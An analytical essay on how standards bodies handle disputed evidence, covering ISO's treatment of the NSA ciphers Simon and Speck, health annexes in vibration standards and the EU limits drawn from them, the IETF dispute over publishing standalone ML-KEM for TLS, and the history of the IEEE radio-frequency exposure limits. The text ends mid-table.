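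A bigger difference is that the strongest objection to Dual_EC_DRBG does not seem to have reached ISO in time. Certicom kept quiet, Ferguson went to the ANSI committee, and the published criticism came only after ISO had issued its standard. The case is therefore poor evidence that ISO's members will outvote a specific, well-founded warning. It better supports the view that a warning has little effect once a standard is published, since the algorithm stayed in place for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

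By 2015, academic cryptographers were attending ISO's meetings. Orr Dunkelman, a professor at the University of Haifa, represented Israel, and Ashur and Luykx came from KU Leuven in Belgium. Kostyuk and Landau are right that ISO's membership rules make it difficult for academics to take part, but a national body can appoint one who is willing to spend years on the work. These experts could explain a technical objection to their own national bodies, which could then vote on it.

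Distrust of NSA led some of the experts to oppose Simon and Speck. Dunkelman told Menn, "I don't trust the designers." Mitchell, who supported the ciphers, said that trust in American government participants had disappeared. The history also made NSA's assurances less acceptable. Before 2013, NIST had accepted an assurance that NSA had generated the points in Dual EC DRBG securely. In 2017, delegates would not accept a similar assurance about a design that looked less suspicious. No one can know whether the same experts would have blocked the ciphers if a university had proposed them with the same gaps in the explanation. A university would probably have filled those gaps, since it would have had no secret analysis to protect.

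Another ISO subcommittee, SC 31, accepted the ciphers. It handles automatic identification and belongs to the same joint technical committee as SC 27. In November 2018, seven months after the vote at Wuhan, ISO and IEC published its standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that let a warehouse track its stock, as ISO/IEC 29167-21 and ISO/IEC 29167-22.

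Trust in NSA had not grown between April and November, and the general rules on consensus had not changed, but SC 31 had a different membership and a different need. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* stressed that tags have very little power or circuitry to spare, which makes them hard to protect with ordinary ciphers. It is hard to say which difference mattered more without knowing who attended SC 31's meetings or how its members voted. The objections at Wuhan stopped one document but did not keep the ciphers out of ISO's catalogue. A company that buys tags built to the radio standards could easily take the ISO number as a sign that ISO's security experts had approved the encryption.

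## Whether an informative annex limits the force of a disputed claim: vibration and health

In two standards on vibration at work, ISO put its uncertain health guidance in informative annexes, which set no requirements. European legislators later set binding limits on the same exposures, so the two standards are a good test of whether the "informative" label keeps tentative science from becoming a rule.

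Vibration reaches workers in two main ways. A tractor shakes its driver through the seat, which may damage the lower back. A chainsaw or grinder shakes the hands, which can cause vibration white finger. In an attack, usually set off by cold, blood temporarily stops flowing to the fingers, which turn pale and may lose all feeling.

The evidence that vibration affects health is much stronger for hands than for backs. Many studies have found more back trouble among people exposed to whole-body vibration, but posture and lifting could explain part of the difference. Michael Griffin, who studied human responses to vibration at the University of Southampton, concluded in *Minimum health and safety requirements for workers exposed to hand-transmitted vibration* (2004) that nobody could yet say how the risk to the back rises with the amount of vibration.

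### Two ways to trade intensity against time

The first ISO standard on whole-body vibration, *Guide for the evaluation of human exposure to whole-body vibration* (1974), contained exposure limits. According to its foreword, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union disapproved of the standard on technical grounds.

The 1997 edition, ISO 2631-1, *Mechanical vibration and shock*, has neither the limits nor a list of dissenting countries. The ISO committee acknowledged the lack of "clear, universally recognized dose-response relationships" and gave this as a reason for offering more numerical guidance on health, which it put in Annex B and marked as for information only. It also wrote that others could use its methods as the basis for their own limits.

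The standard measures vibration as acceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²). For comparison, the acceleration due to gravity is 9.8 m/s². A filter first gives more weight to the frequencies thought to matter most to the body. Because the acceleration keeps changing direction, the basic method then squares the filtered readings, averages them and takes the square root, which gives the root-mean-square (r.m.s.) value.

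A committee that wants to compare a short, rough ride with a long, smooth one also needs a rule for time. Annex B has two. If *a* is the acceleration and *T* the daily exposure time, two exposures are equally severe when they have the same value of:

a × T^(1/2) under the first rule, or a × T^(1/4) under the second.

Suppose the reference is 1 m/s² for four hours, and a driver is exposed for 15 minutes, a sixteenth of the time. The square root of 16 is 4, so the first rule treats 4 m/s² as equivalent. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the second rule allows only 2 m/s².

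The first rule assumes that harm depends on the total energy of the vibration. The second uses the vibration dose value (VDV), which adds up the fourth power of the acceleration over time. Doubling the acceleration counts as much as multiplying the time by 16, so a few hard jolts can dominate the result.

The committee drew a "health guidance caution zone" for each rule. It wrote that health effects below a zone "have not been clearly documented and/or objectively observed", that caution is appropriate inside it, and that "health risks are likely" above it. The two zones nearly coincide for a four-hour exposure, but for ten minutes of steady vibration the first runs from 3 to 6 m/s² and the second from about 1.2 to 2.5 m/s². A driver exposed to 2.7 m/s² for ten minutes is therefore below the first zone and above the second, so the same annex can support both the conclusion that harm has not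 been clearly documented and the conclusion that it is likely.

In *A comparison of standardized methods for predicting the hazards of whole-body vibration*, Griffin (1998) listed about a dozen such problems. The standard was unclear about which postures it covered and how to combine vibration in several directions. It gave two inconsistent tests for when to use the alternatives to r.m.s., and users had to choose between its rules for exposure time. Griffin concluded that the standard would "cause unnecessary confusion". In a companion paper, *A comparison of evaluations and assessments obtained using alternative standards*, Lewis and Griffin (1998) found that the choice of method made a large practical difference. For three of the more severe motions, the estimates of a safe daily exposure time differed by more than 250%, and the VDV gave the more cautious estimate.

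Griffin had worked on the fourth-power method since the early 1980s, so he was not a neutral critic. The Vibration Injury Network's *Review of methods for evaluating human exposure to whole-body vibration* (2001), from an EU-funded project, made many of the same criticisms and called the energy rule "more convenient than realistic". But Griffin's institute led that project, so the review's support is not fully independent.

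The committee does not seem to have published a reply. In its 1997 foreword, it justified r.m.s. by practical experience and the wish to keep existing measurements comparable, but acknowledged that several laboratories had found that r.m.s. underestimates the effects of vibration with large peaks. Opinion outside the committee was divided. Brereton and Nelson (2000), in *Whole body vibration emission and the machinery directive*, noted that some researchers had found injury rates rising with r.m.s. exposure, while others suspected that high-acceleration events were the cause.

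Printing both rules was a defensible way to report that disagreement, but the committee was wrong not to explain when each rule applied or what evidence supported it. An employer with a driver whose exposure fell between the zones could choose the more convenient rule and still cite ISO.

### How long until white finger

The standard on hand-transmitted vibration, ISO 5349-1:2001, has a more precise claim in its annex. India adopted the text without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2007). In its scope, the committee wrote that the document "does not define limits of safe vibration exposure". Informative Annex C then gives a formula for the number of years before 10% of a group of workers can be expected to have attacks of white finger:

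D = 31.8 × A(8)^(−1.06)

D is the group's average exposure in years. A(8) is the daily exposure, converted to an equivalent steady level over eight hours. The conversion uses the energy rule, under which cutting the exposure time to a quarter halves the equivalent level, so a grinder that vibrates at 5 m/s² for two hours a day gives an A(8) of 2.5 m/s².

For an A(8) of 2.5, the formula gives 31.8 ÷ 2.64, or about 12 years. For an A(8) of 5, it gives 31.8 ÷ 5.51, or about 5.8 years. Doubling the vibration slightly more than halves the time.

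The committee had good reasons to call this relationship "tentative". Almost all the underlying studies covered people who used one type of tool nearly every day, mainly tools such as chainsaws, grinders and rock drills. The studies reported vibration only in the strongest direction, so the committee had to apply correction factors to convert the results to its newer measure, which combines three directions. The formula cannot predict what will happen to an individual. Elsewhere in the standard, the committee noted that the share of exposed workers with white finger ranged from 0 to 100% across groups.

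The 12-year figure is also less secure than the 5.8-year one. The committee tabulated values for one to ten years of exposure and offered the formula for interpolating between them. Ten years corresponds to an A(8) of about 3 m/s², so applying the formula to 2.5 m/s² means extrapolating beyond the table. The extrapolation is modest, since the underlying studies included exposures of up to 25 years, but the annex does not give a 12-year value.

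Some of the doubtful science was in the binding part of ISO 5349-1. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must use its energy rule and its frequency weighting. The committee explained only in Annex C that there was a "shortage of data" linking daily exposure time to health. It also admitted there that nobody knew whether the weighting suited nerve, joint and blood-vessel injuries equally well. The informative label therefore applied to the committee's doubts about its requirements as well as to its tentative formula.

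Later research further supported those doubts. Griffin reported in a 2004 review that both the weighting and the time rule could be improved, drawing partly on a study he had published the year before with Massimo Bovenzi and Chris Nelson. Some studies predicted white finger better without any frequency weighting. The standard counts vibration at 31.5 cycles per second about four times as heavily as the same acceleration at 125. If the weighting understated a tool's vibration by a factor of four, a calculated A(8) of 2.5 would correspond to 10, and the formula would give less than three years instead of 12.

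### From the annexes to a legal limit

In June 2002, the EU adopted *Directive 2002/44/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which required every member state to have vibration limits in national law by July 2005. For each type of vibration, it sets an action value and a limit value. Employers must run a programme to reduce exposure when it exceeds the action value. They may not expose workers to vibration above the limit value, apart from some exceptions and transitional periods.

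For hand vibration, the action value is an A(8) of 2.5 m/s² and the limit is 5 m/s². For whole-body vibration, the action value is 0.5 m/s² and the limit is 1.15 m/s², averaged over eight hours by the r.m.s. method. A member state can instead use vibration dose values (VDVs) of 9.1 and 21 m/s^1.75.

The Directive requires employers to assess whole-body vibration in accordance with several chapters of ISO 2631-1 and with its "Annex A and Annex B". Annex A is normative and Annex B is informative, but the legislators cited them together without mentioning the difference. The Directive also allows either r.m.s. or VDV, which carries the disagreement in Annex B into law.

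However, the levels do not come directly from the annex. This table compares the EU limits, as Griffin calculated them for different exposure times, with the upper boundaries of the two caution zones. All figures are in m/s² and assume steady vibration.

| Daily exposure | Top of r.m.s. zone | EU limit, r.m.s. | Top of VDV zone | EU limit, VDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.0 | 25.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
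| 10 minutes | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 hours | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

Every EU limit is above the top of the matching zone, in the region where the ISO committee thought health risks were likely. The VDV limits appear to have been converted from the r.m.s. limits so that the two agree at eight hours. Griffin thought the choice of eight hours was arbitrary.

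The mismatch is worst at short durations. A ten-minute exposure at 5 m/s² is legal in a country that chose r.m.s. but illegal in one that chose VDV. The ISO committee had kept its r.m.s. zone flat below ten minutes so that the permitted vibration would not keep rising as exposures got shorter. The legislators used the same square-root rule without this cap, which allows 25.2 m/s² for one minute, more than two and a half times gravity. Griffin said this "cannot be considered safe for anyone in any environment", and assumed that many of the legislators and their advisers either did not know what their formula allowed or did not realise how severe it was.

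The connection is harder to establish for hands. The Directive cites the measurement chapters of ISO 5349-1 and its normative Annex A, but it does not mention Annex C or white finger rates. The ISO committee had written that Annex C could be used to define exposure criteria, so legislators would not have been misusing it by doing that. But the action values could also have come from EU machinery law, which uses the same thresholds. It requires manufacturers to state a machine's vibration in its handbook if it exceeds 2.5 m/s² for hands or 0.5 m/s² for the whole body. The Commission had published its first proposal for the Directive in 1993, before either ISO edition existed, and Parliament and Council negotiated the final text in April 2002.

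Griffin described the EU numbers as based on the ISO guidance but apparently in conflict with it. This seems right for whole-body vibration, where Annex B influenced the choice of measures more than the level of protection. For hand vibration, the formula in Annex C is more useful for interpreting the limits than for explaining their origin.

The informative label did have some effect. A country could adopt ISO 2631-1 without accepting either caution zone, and a legislature had to take responsibility for its own limits. Others used the standards as the committees had intended. The International Labour Organization's code of practice, *Vibration*, for example, referred to both vibration standards for their methods and advised that exposure limits should follow current knowledge. Critics could also check the law against the annexes, which made it easier for Griffin to show that 10% of a group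 working at the legal limit for hand vibration might develop white finger in under six years.

But the law omitted these qualifications. For hands, the legislators cited only the measurement chapters and Annex A, leaving out the committee's warning against extending the time rule to very short exposures and large accelerations. For one minute of exposure a day, the EU limit for hands works out to about 110 m/s², although the studies behind Annex C covered tools only up to 30 m/s². The Directive also does not state how many workers the limits should protect.

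The Directive also applies the same limits to people who sit and people who stand. According to BSI's *Mechanical vibration*, a guide to the health effects, most whole-body data come from seated people and there are few on people who stand.

The legislators also gave workers whose exposure exceeds the action value for whole-body vibration a right to health surveillance, although no test can distinguish back damage caused by vibration from ordinary back trouble. In Britain, the Society of Occupational Medicine's *HAVS and Whole Body Vibration* (2023) advises against routine surveillance for whole-body vibration and suggests monitoring back pain as part of general health checks.

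The Directive partly remedies this by requiring employers to eliminate vibration risks at source or reduce them to a minimum, whether or not exposure reaches the action value. Griffin considered this duty the key message but expected the "magic numbers" to get more attention. An inspector can quickly compare a reading with 5 m/s², but deciding whether an employer has reduced a risk to a minimum takes judgement and is open to dispute.

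### A new edition after 29 years

ISO amended its whole-body vibration standard in 2010 but left the 1997 edition in force. It abandoned several attempts to revise the standard before marking it for revision in April 2023. A full draft followed in March 2026, and voting on it closed on 6 June, according to ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock*, a status page for the project. The scope published in Dansk Standard's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2026) explicitly covers vibration with regular or occasional shocks, but the health guidance remains in an informative annex. ISO is also drafting a separate standard that would add posture to the assessment of seated workers. Its method, described in ISO's *Mechanical vibration*, applies a posture index to the r.m.s. value, so it would build on the measure that Griffin criticised.

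A better Annex B would not automatically change European law, because the Directive cites the 1997 edition. As adopted, the Directive lets the Commission use a committee procedure to update the technical annex, including the references to ISO standards. That procedure does not cover the limits, which are in Article 3, so changing them would require new legislation.

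## Whether publishing an option without recommending it resolves a dispute: ML-KEM in internet encryption

ISO's annexes on vibration were parts of standards that it otherwise expected people to follow, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has put a similar label on a whole specification. In 2026 it approved a document explaining how to set up secure web connections using only ML-KEM, the design that NIST standardised after its contest for encryption that can resist attacks by quantum computers. The IETF does not recommend this method. Participants largely agreed that it should not do so yet, but they argued for more than a year over whether to publish the document at all.

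### One lock or two

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers need a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. They create it at the start of the connection using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Until recently, TLS connections nearly always used elliptic curves to create the key, often through a method called X25519. A large enough quantum computer could break X25519, so an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

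ML-KEM does the same job with different mathematics, in three steps:

1. The browser generates a public key and a private key, and sends the public one to the server.
2. The server uses the public key and some random data to produce a 32-byte secret and a ciphertext. It sends back the ciphertext.
3. The browser uses its private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext.

The computers can use ML-KEM alone, or they can use a hybrid method, which also runs X25519 and mixes both results into the key. An attacker has to break both to read a hybrid connection. If someone found a fast attack on ML-KEM in 2032, before anyone had a large quantum computer, X25519 would still protect recordings of hybrid connections, but the attacker could read every recorded connection that had relied on ML-KEM alone.

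Using a second method alongside ML-KEM adds little data or computing time. In the most common combination, X25519MLKEM768, the browser sends 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519, an increase of less than 3%. Andrew Lee, who campaigned against the standalone document, put the extra computing time at under a millisecond in a message quoted in Christian Huitema's *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026). Chrome, Edge and recent versions of Firefox offer the combined method automatically. According to Cloudflare figures cited in Antipov's *ML-KEM*, the combined method protects up to two-thirds of the human traffic on the company's network.

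### Why anyone would want only one

Nobody has broken ML-KEM, but its critics say that someone might. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who calculated the failure rates in NIST's contest, has led the opposition. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), he wrote that researchers had by then broken 36% of the designs that NIST picked for the contest's second round. One of them was SIKE, which an earlier experiment had used on tens of millions of real TLS connections, by Bernstein's estimate. The experimenters had combined it with an elliptic curve, so users kept their ordinary protection when SIKE failed.

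Bernstein also accuses NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement for weakened cryptography, and notes that one of NSA's programmes requires two independent layers of encryption. Paul Wouters, then the IETF area director responsible for the TLS working group, replied in an assessment for the IETF (2025) that ML-KEM came out of a public international competition and was hardly an algorithm dictated by one state.

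Bugs are a more immediate risk than a mathematical break, because programmers have had less practice with ML-KEM. Even John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson, who wanted the standalone option for telecom networks, accepted that such bugs might currently be a bigger danger than quantum computers are to X25519. He expected that to change within a few years.

Supporters of publication mostly point to existing demand for the option. Some governments and certification bodies rely on NIST's choices, and NSA's rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM alone. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the groups behind Wi-Fi and the O-RAN mobile network specifications supported publication, and that 3GPP, which writes the main mobile phone standards, asked for stable references to cite. OpenSSL and other widely used encryption software already included standalone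 ML-KEM. If the IETF refused to describe it, engineers would have to rely on vendors' documentation.

Wouters also argued on technical grounds that combining methods adds complexity, as the IETF's long discussions of how to do it had shown. He added that once large quantum computers exist, the elliptic-curve half will add little, so engineers might as well gain experience with ML-KEM alone.

The procurement argument has since weakened. In October 2026 NIST confirmed that products using combined key exchange can obtain the US government's FIPS 140 certificate, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). A supplier therefore does not need the standalone method to get that certificate, although a buyer whose rules prescribe ML-KEM alone still needs it.

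Mattsson's practical argument about message size has a similar gap. Some older network equipment fails when the browser's opening message does not fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs 800 bytes and fits, while the usual combination needs 1,216 and often does not. But as Mattsson pointed out, the smallest version combined with X25519 would need only 832 bytes, so it would fit too. He still wanted the standalone version because it was already in a long-term release of OpenSSL, and a new combination would take years to get there. That delay is a good reason to publish something soon, but not a security or engineering reason to leave out the elliptic curve.

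Both sides accept that the combined method stays secure as long as either half does. They disagree about how likely ML-KEM is to fail, a factual question that nobody can settle today, and about whether other people should be free to take that risk. Wouters wrote that the objections seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust", which is fair but equally true of the supporters' confidence in ML-KEM.

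### Published but not recommended

The IETF publishes its documents as Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Some are on the standards track, and others are Informational, meaning they are not standards. TLS also has a public registry that gives each method a number and marks it Y (yes), N (no) or D (discouraged) in a column headed "Recommended".

The working group gave all three sizes of ML-KEM an N in the standalone document, which is Informational. The combined methods are on the standards track, and one of them, X25519MLKEM768, has a Y. When the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents for publication, first approved the combined methods in February 2026, it recorded that participants could not yet agree on which ones to mark Y.

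By contrast, another IETF group specified lattice encryption such as ML-KEM only in combined form for OpenPGP, a standard used to encrypt email.

Bernstein objects that readers will treat an RFC as a standard whatever its label. He titled one of his blog posts, listed in cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), "A standard by any other name". Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed publication, made the same prediction. D. Hugh Redelmeier, a newcomer to the debate, said that the most effective way not to recommend something is not to standardise it.

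Huitema was not persuaded. He said that the IETF had already settled that the combined method was better, and that the RFC series had always contained all kinds of documents. He cited RFC 1796, *Not All RFCs are Standards*, as an example of this long-standing preference for publishing over hiding. But he had co-written that document in 1995 to correct a widespread belief that publication as an RFC conferred some recognition, so it also supports Bernstein's claim about how people read RFCs.

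Viktor Dukhovni (2026) replied in the same discussion that the document only had to explain correctly how to use ML-KEM alone, for those who choose to, and mention the important security issues. He doubted that refusing to publish would do more than delay its use. He noted that OpenSSL supports both methods but enables only the combined one by default, and that both ends of a connection must change their settings to use ML-KEM alone.

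### Appeals and three last calls

An IETF working group first decides whether to adopt a draft and later holds a "last call" on whether to publish it. Two of the TLS group's chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked the group on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt the ML-KEM draft and declared consensus on 15 April. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and stood aside.

A participant who disputes such a decision can take it to the chairs, then the area director, then the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Bernstein complained to the chairs on the day of the decision and to the area directors on 5 June. Wouters would not process the complaint, partly because Bernstein had refused to let the IETF modify its text. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) explains that contributors grant that right when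 they take part. The IESG denied Bernstein's appeal on 1 October without ruling on the adoption, and invited him to file again.

Bernstein removed the disputed paragraph and refiled on 6 October. Wouters rejected this version because it did not follow a format in an IESG statement dated 1 October, which Bernstein says he could not have known about. After another refusal and another appeal, the IESG (2025) declined on 31 October to discuss the procedural points further. It acknowledged that one question was still open, whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus, and asked Wouters to answer it. Wouters answered the next day that the chairs had been right.

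The full assessment had taken more than six months, and it came from the official whose conduct Bernstein was appealing. Bernstein caused some of the delay by insisting on his copyright terms. But the IESG could have asked its narrow question in August and given it to someone else.

The draft's first working group last call ran from 5 to 26 November. Salowey (2025), in *WG Last Call*, reported no consensus to publish the document "as is". The largest group wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a few did not want it published. The chairs asked for new text on why to prefer the combined method.

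Bernstein thought this last call was improper because the group had never validly adopted the draft, and he complained that opponents had to keep repeating themselves. Nico had also argued against adoption, but in *WG Last Call* (2026) he disagreed with reopening that decision. He wrote that because the appeals had failed, nobody could hold up publication in the hope of a different answer on adoption.

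That exchange took place in February 2026, during the second last call. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had built a formal model of TLS, asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection". In the thread preserved by Kobeissi (2026), David Adrian replied, "Rough consensus is not veto-based." Each was partly right, because the IETF's rule lets a technical objection stop a draft only until the group has answered it.

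The chairs announced a third last call on 24 June. In the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), they asked whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM, and said they would drop the draft if the answer was no. They also asked people to "refrain from further discussion", because most of the arguments had come up several times. The request was understandable after more than a year, but it made the call look a lot like a vote.

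Each side thought the other was bringing in extra supporters. Lee sent opponents to a web page explaining how to take part, and complained that an NSA employee who had never posted to the mailing list before had written in support. Redelmeier joined the list to counter such recruitment and admitted to being part of it too. Dukhovni said that campaigns to recruit people who did not normally participate had substantially undermined the call.

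The chairs had also restricted Bernstein's posts, first for 30 days in October 2025, citing "disruptive behavior". During the third last call, according to Lee, his messages again needed approval, which could take two business days, and the stated reason was the copyright notice he attached to them. In a message to the third *WG Last Call* (2026), Bernstein wrote that others were welcome to copy his text but not to alter it, as he said the IESG had done with an earlier appeal. He could still take part, and the list's archive contains his response of 27 June, but the restrictions made him slower to answer than his opponents in a two-week call.

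On 30 June the IAB denied Bernstein's latest appeal, and on 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. The next day's draft included the official definition of N and a new warning about random numbers. During ML-KEM's second step, the browser recovers the exact random data that the server used. If the server has a bad generator, such as Dual_EC_DRBG, this data could help an attacker predict the generator's later output. A reply in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) pointed out that TLS also exposes random data in other places. The combined method has the same weakness because it contains ML-KEM, so the warning does not help anyone choose between it and ML-KEM alone.

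The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then gave the whole IETF two weeks to comment, from 30 July to 13 August. The IESG had already approved a similar Informational document on 8 July, for digital signatures that rely only on another of NIST's new designs (*Document Action*, 2026).

The IESG approved the standalone ML-KEM document after the deadline. The status page for *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), last updated on 12 October, listed version 11 in the publication queue, waiting for its first editor. The document had no RFC number and was still Informational, and all three ML-KEM sizes were still marked "N".

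### Whether the chairs judged agreement correctly

The available counts come from different people, who did not all count in the same way:

| Call | Support and opposition | Chairs' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent (Wouters) | Consensus to adopt |
| First last call, November 2025 | No figures; the largest group wanted to publish unchanged (Salowey) | No consensus to publish as it stood |
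| Second last call, February 2026 | 21 for, 22 against (Lee) | No published count; they held another call |
| Third last call, June to July 2026 | "Roughly 7/10" in favour among selected participants (chairs) | Rough consensus to publish |

The adoption decision looks sound. Excluding the ambivalent participant, 79% were in favour, which would pass even ISO's tests for an International Standard if those tests applied to individuals. Wouters also addressed the main arguments. For example, some opponents had called the lack of a second lock a "basic flaw". He answered that ML-KEM had no known flaw and that the IETF was not phasing out elliptic curves used alone. Bernstein replied that Wouters had never defined rough consensus or answered his complaint point by point. He also objected that IETF documents claim "consensus" when the group has reached only rough consensus.

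The July 2026 decision is much harder to check. More people supported publication than opposed it, but the chairs said that raw numbers did not establish rough consensus. Their figure of seven in ten covered people who had participated before the call or had shown expertise. They had good reason to filter the responses, since a simple count would have rewarded whichever side ran the better campaign, but the result then depends on who passed the filter. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

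Outsiders can reread the emails but can't tell which senders the chairs treated as experts. The percentage also doesn't show whether the group had answered the objections, and rough consensus is supposed to depend on that. Lange wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Muhammad Usama Sardar, another earlier critic, said that changes to the draft had resolved his technical objections, though he took no position on publication. A short explanation of why the chairs considered each major objection answered would have been more useful than a percentage.

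Ivezic, a security consultant, thought that publishing was defensible but criticized the way support was counted. Both judgments seem right. Opinion may well have shifted, because the combined method had been marked as recommended after the second last call and the chairs were now asking whether to publish any such document. But the chairs have not given outsiders enough information to confirm a shift. If seven in ten participants did support publication, ISO's rules would have allowed a Technical Specification but not an International Standard, because more than a quarter would have been opposed.

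### Whether the label conveys the disagreement

Even if the chairs judged the group's opinion correctly, a reader could still misunderstand the result. A programmer who consults the registry will see a Y beside X25519MLKEM768 and an N beside each standalone version, which makes it fairly clear which to choose but not why the standalone versions have an N. Under the definition reproduced in Connolly's draft, an N means that the IETF has not evaluated the item and that "no consensus exists" about its suitability, but the IETF may also agree on an N because an item has only limited uses.

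The same letter can therefore mean that nobody reviewed a method, that experts reviewed it and disagreed, or that they agreed it was for specialists. Participants had argued about the standalone method for more than a year, and Wouters had found a "strong consensus" against recommending it for now. They discussed using D instead. A D would have been harder to overlook, but it would also have meant that the IETF discouraged the method, a position many supporters did not accept.

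The security section states that the combined method remains secure if one of its parts fails, and that implementers must weigh their own needs. It does not mention that cryptographers opposed publication, or why. ISO's old type 1 reports were more informative about disagreement because the foreword had to explain why the committee had failed to agree.

The opening page of Connolly's document may give the wrong impression. IETF documents approved by consensus, such as Kwiatkowski's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* on the combined methods, carry a standard sentence saying that they represent "the consensus of the IETF community". The IETF has marked Connolly's document to carry this sentence too. An Informational RFC also states at the start that it is not a standard, but a buyer could easily conclude that the experts agreed about the method. The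 N and its definition come near the end, in a section about registry entries.

Wouters decided that the working group should judge the value of an RFC without considering how outsiders might interpret it. He noted that the IETF itself had little agreement on the matter. His decision allowed the group to move on but didn't answer Bernstein's main objection, because the compromise protects users only if the people who choose their encryption notice and understand the label.

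According to Lee, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told the working group that it planned to use the RFC to recommend standalone ML-KEM in government guidance. If it does, it will be telling Canadian officials to use a method that the IETF published without recommending, much as European employers had to apply an annex that ISO had marked as informative. The agency may have good reasons, and it is entitled to judge the risk differently. A clearer test will come when companies with no such guidance to follow start writing the RFC's number into their contracts. If many of them demand ML-KEM alone without mentioning the N, Bernstein and Lange will have been right about how people read RFCs.

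## Whether "no established effect" reports the evidence or decides the question: radio-frequency exposure limits

An N in the IETF's registry may reflect a dispute among experts, but anyone can still use the method. Disagreement matters more in IEEE C95.1, the leading American standard on human exposure to radio waves. Its committee sets limits to protect against "established" adverse health effects, and an effect counts as established only if the scientific community agrees that it occurs. A harm that researchers still dispute therefore does not affect the limits.

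Defenders of this rule say it keeps the committee from changing the limits for every phone and radio mast because of one alarming study. Critics say readers take "no established effect" to mean "safe", when the committee has found only that the evidence of harm did not meet its standard.

### Heat, and the claim of harm without it

Phones, radio masts, Wi-Fi routers and radar send out radio-frequency fields, and the body turns the energy it absorbs into heat. The usual measure of this absorption is the specific absorption rate (SAR), in watts per kilogram of body weight (W/kg). A resting 70-kilogram adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat. Absorbing 4 W/kg over the whole body would add 280 watts, about as much as a brisk walk, while 0.08 W/kg would add less than 6 watts.

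Everyone accepts that strong fields can burn tissue or overheat the body. The disputed claim is that much weaker fields, which hardly warm tissue, can cause cancer, infertility or other harm over years of exposure. Radio waves carry too little energy to break chemical bonds directly, as X-rays can, so any such harm would need another mechanism. In the current edition of the standard, IEEE (2019) reported "no reproducible low-level (nonthermal) adverse health effects" and no accepted theory that would explain them.

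### A limit for radar operators

The first American limit came from concern about radar. According to *Early Research on the Biological Effects of Microwave Radiation* (Cook, Steneck and colleagues, 1980), reports of injuries nearly ended medical research on microwave heating in the late 1940s and early 1950s, while military and industrial interest in the hazards grew. In 1953, a limit of 100 milliwatts per square centimetre (mW/cm²) was proposed, based on a quick calculation of how much heat a 70-kilogram man could get rid of. This was clearly too high, because a person with one square metre of body facing the beam would intercept 1,000 watts, ten times the heat that a resting body produces.

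The historian Nicholas Steneck and three colleagues traced what happened next in *The Origins of U.S. Safety Standards for Microwave Radiation* (Steneck, Cook and colleagues, 1980), using unpublished papers, interviews and questionnaires. They found that the main participants agreed that the figure needed a safety factor but wanted very different ones. The table also includes the Soviet limit for a full working day, which dates from the late 1950s.

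| Source | Safety factor applied to 100 mW/cm² | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| US military | 10 | 10 mW/cm² |
| General Electric | 100 | 1 mW/cm² |
| Bell Telephone Laboratories | 1,000 | 0.1 mW/cm² |
| Soviet Union | None; separate research | 0.01 mW/cm² |

The military's figure prevailed and became the first C95.1 standard in 1966. *New IEEE EMF Exposure Safety Standard* (Chou, 2019) describes that two-page document as resting on a simple thermal model. C-K. Chou chairs the committee responsible for the limits but gave this talk in a personal capacity.

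The Soviet limit was a thousand times lower than the American one. Soviet researchers had reported headaches, fatigue and changes in the nervous system among workers exposed to weak fields. Many American scientists distrusted these reports because they gave few details of the exposures or the methods. The Soviet authorities also wanted their limit to prevent any lasting change in the body's functions, while the Americans wanted theirs to prevent injury.

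Steneck and colleagues concluded that the people who chose 10 mW/cm² did not expect it to do serious harm, and did not accept the popular accusation that the American military had sacrificed truth and public welfare to national defence. But those people were thinking about war and radar and hardly discussed the general public. A medical consultant at Hughes Aircraft who reviewed the early military research had warned that it was too limited to rely on. Steneck and colleagues argued that a standard setter needs to know only the level at which a harm appears, not how it comes about. The committee must still decide whether a harm has appeared, which was the main disagreement with the Soviet researchers.

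### From hungry animals to a public limit

The committee gave up the simple heat calculation in its 1982 edition. Agreement came slowly, and in May 1981 Microwave News' *ANSI News* (1981) reported that the edition still had no firm completion date. The new edition started from experiments in which researchers trained animals to work for food and then exposed them to radio waves. The animals stopped working at about 4 W/kg. Researchers found this in species from rodents to monkeys and at many frequencies, and the committee considers it the most sensitive effect that laboratories can reliably reproduce.

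The public limit follows in two divisions:

4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 W/kg, and 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08 W/kg

| Step | Result | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained animals stop working for food | About 4 W/kg | Measurement |
| Treat this as the point where harm to people might begin | 4 W/kg | Judgement |
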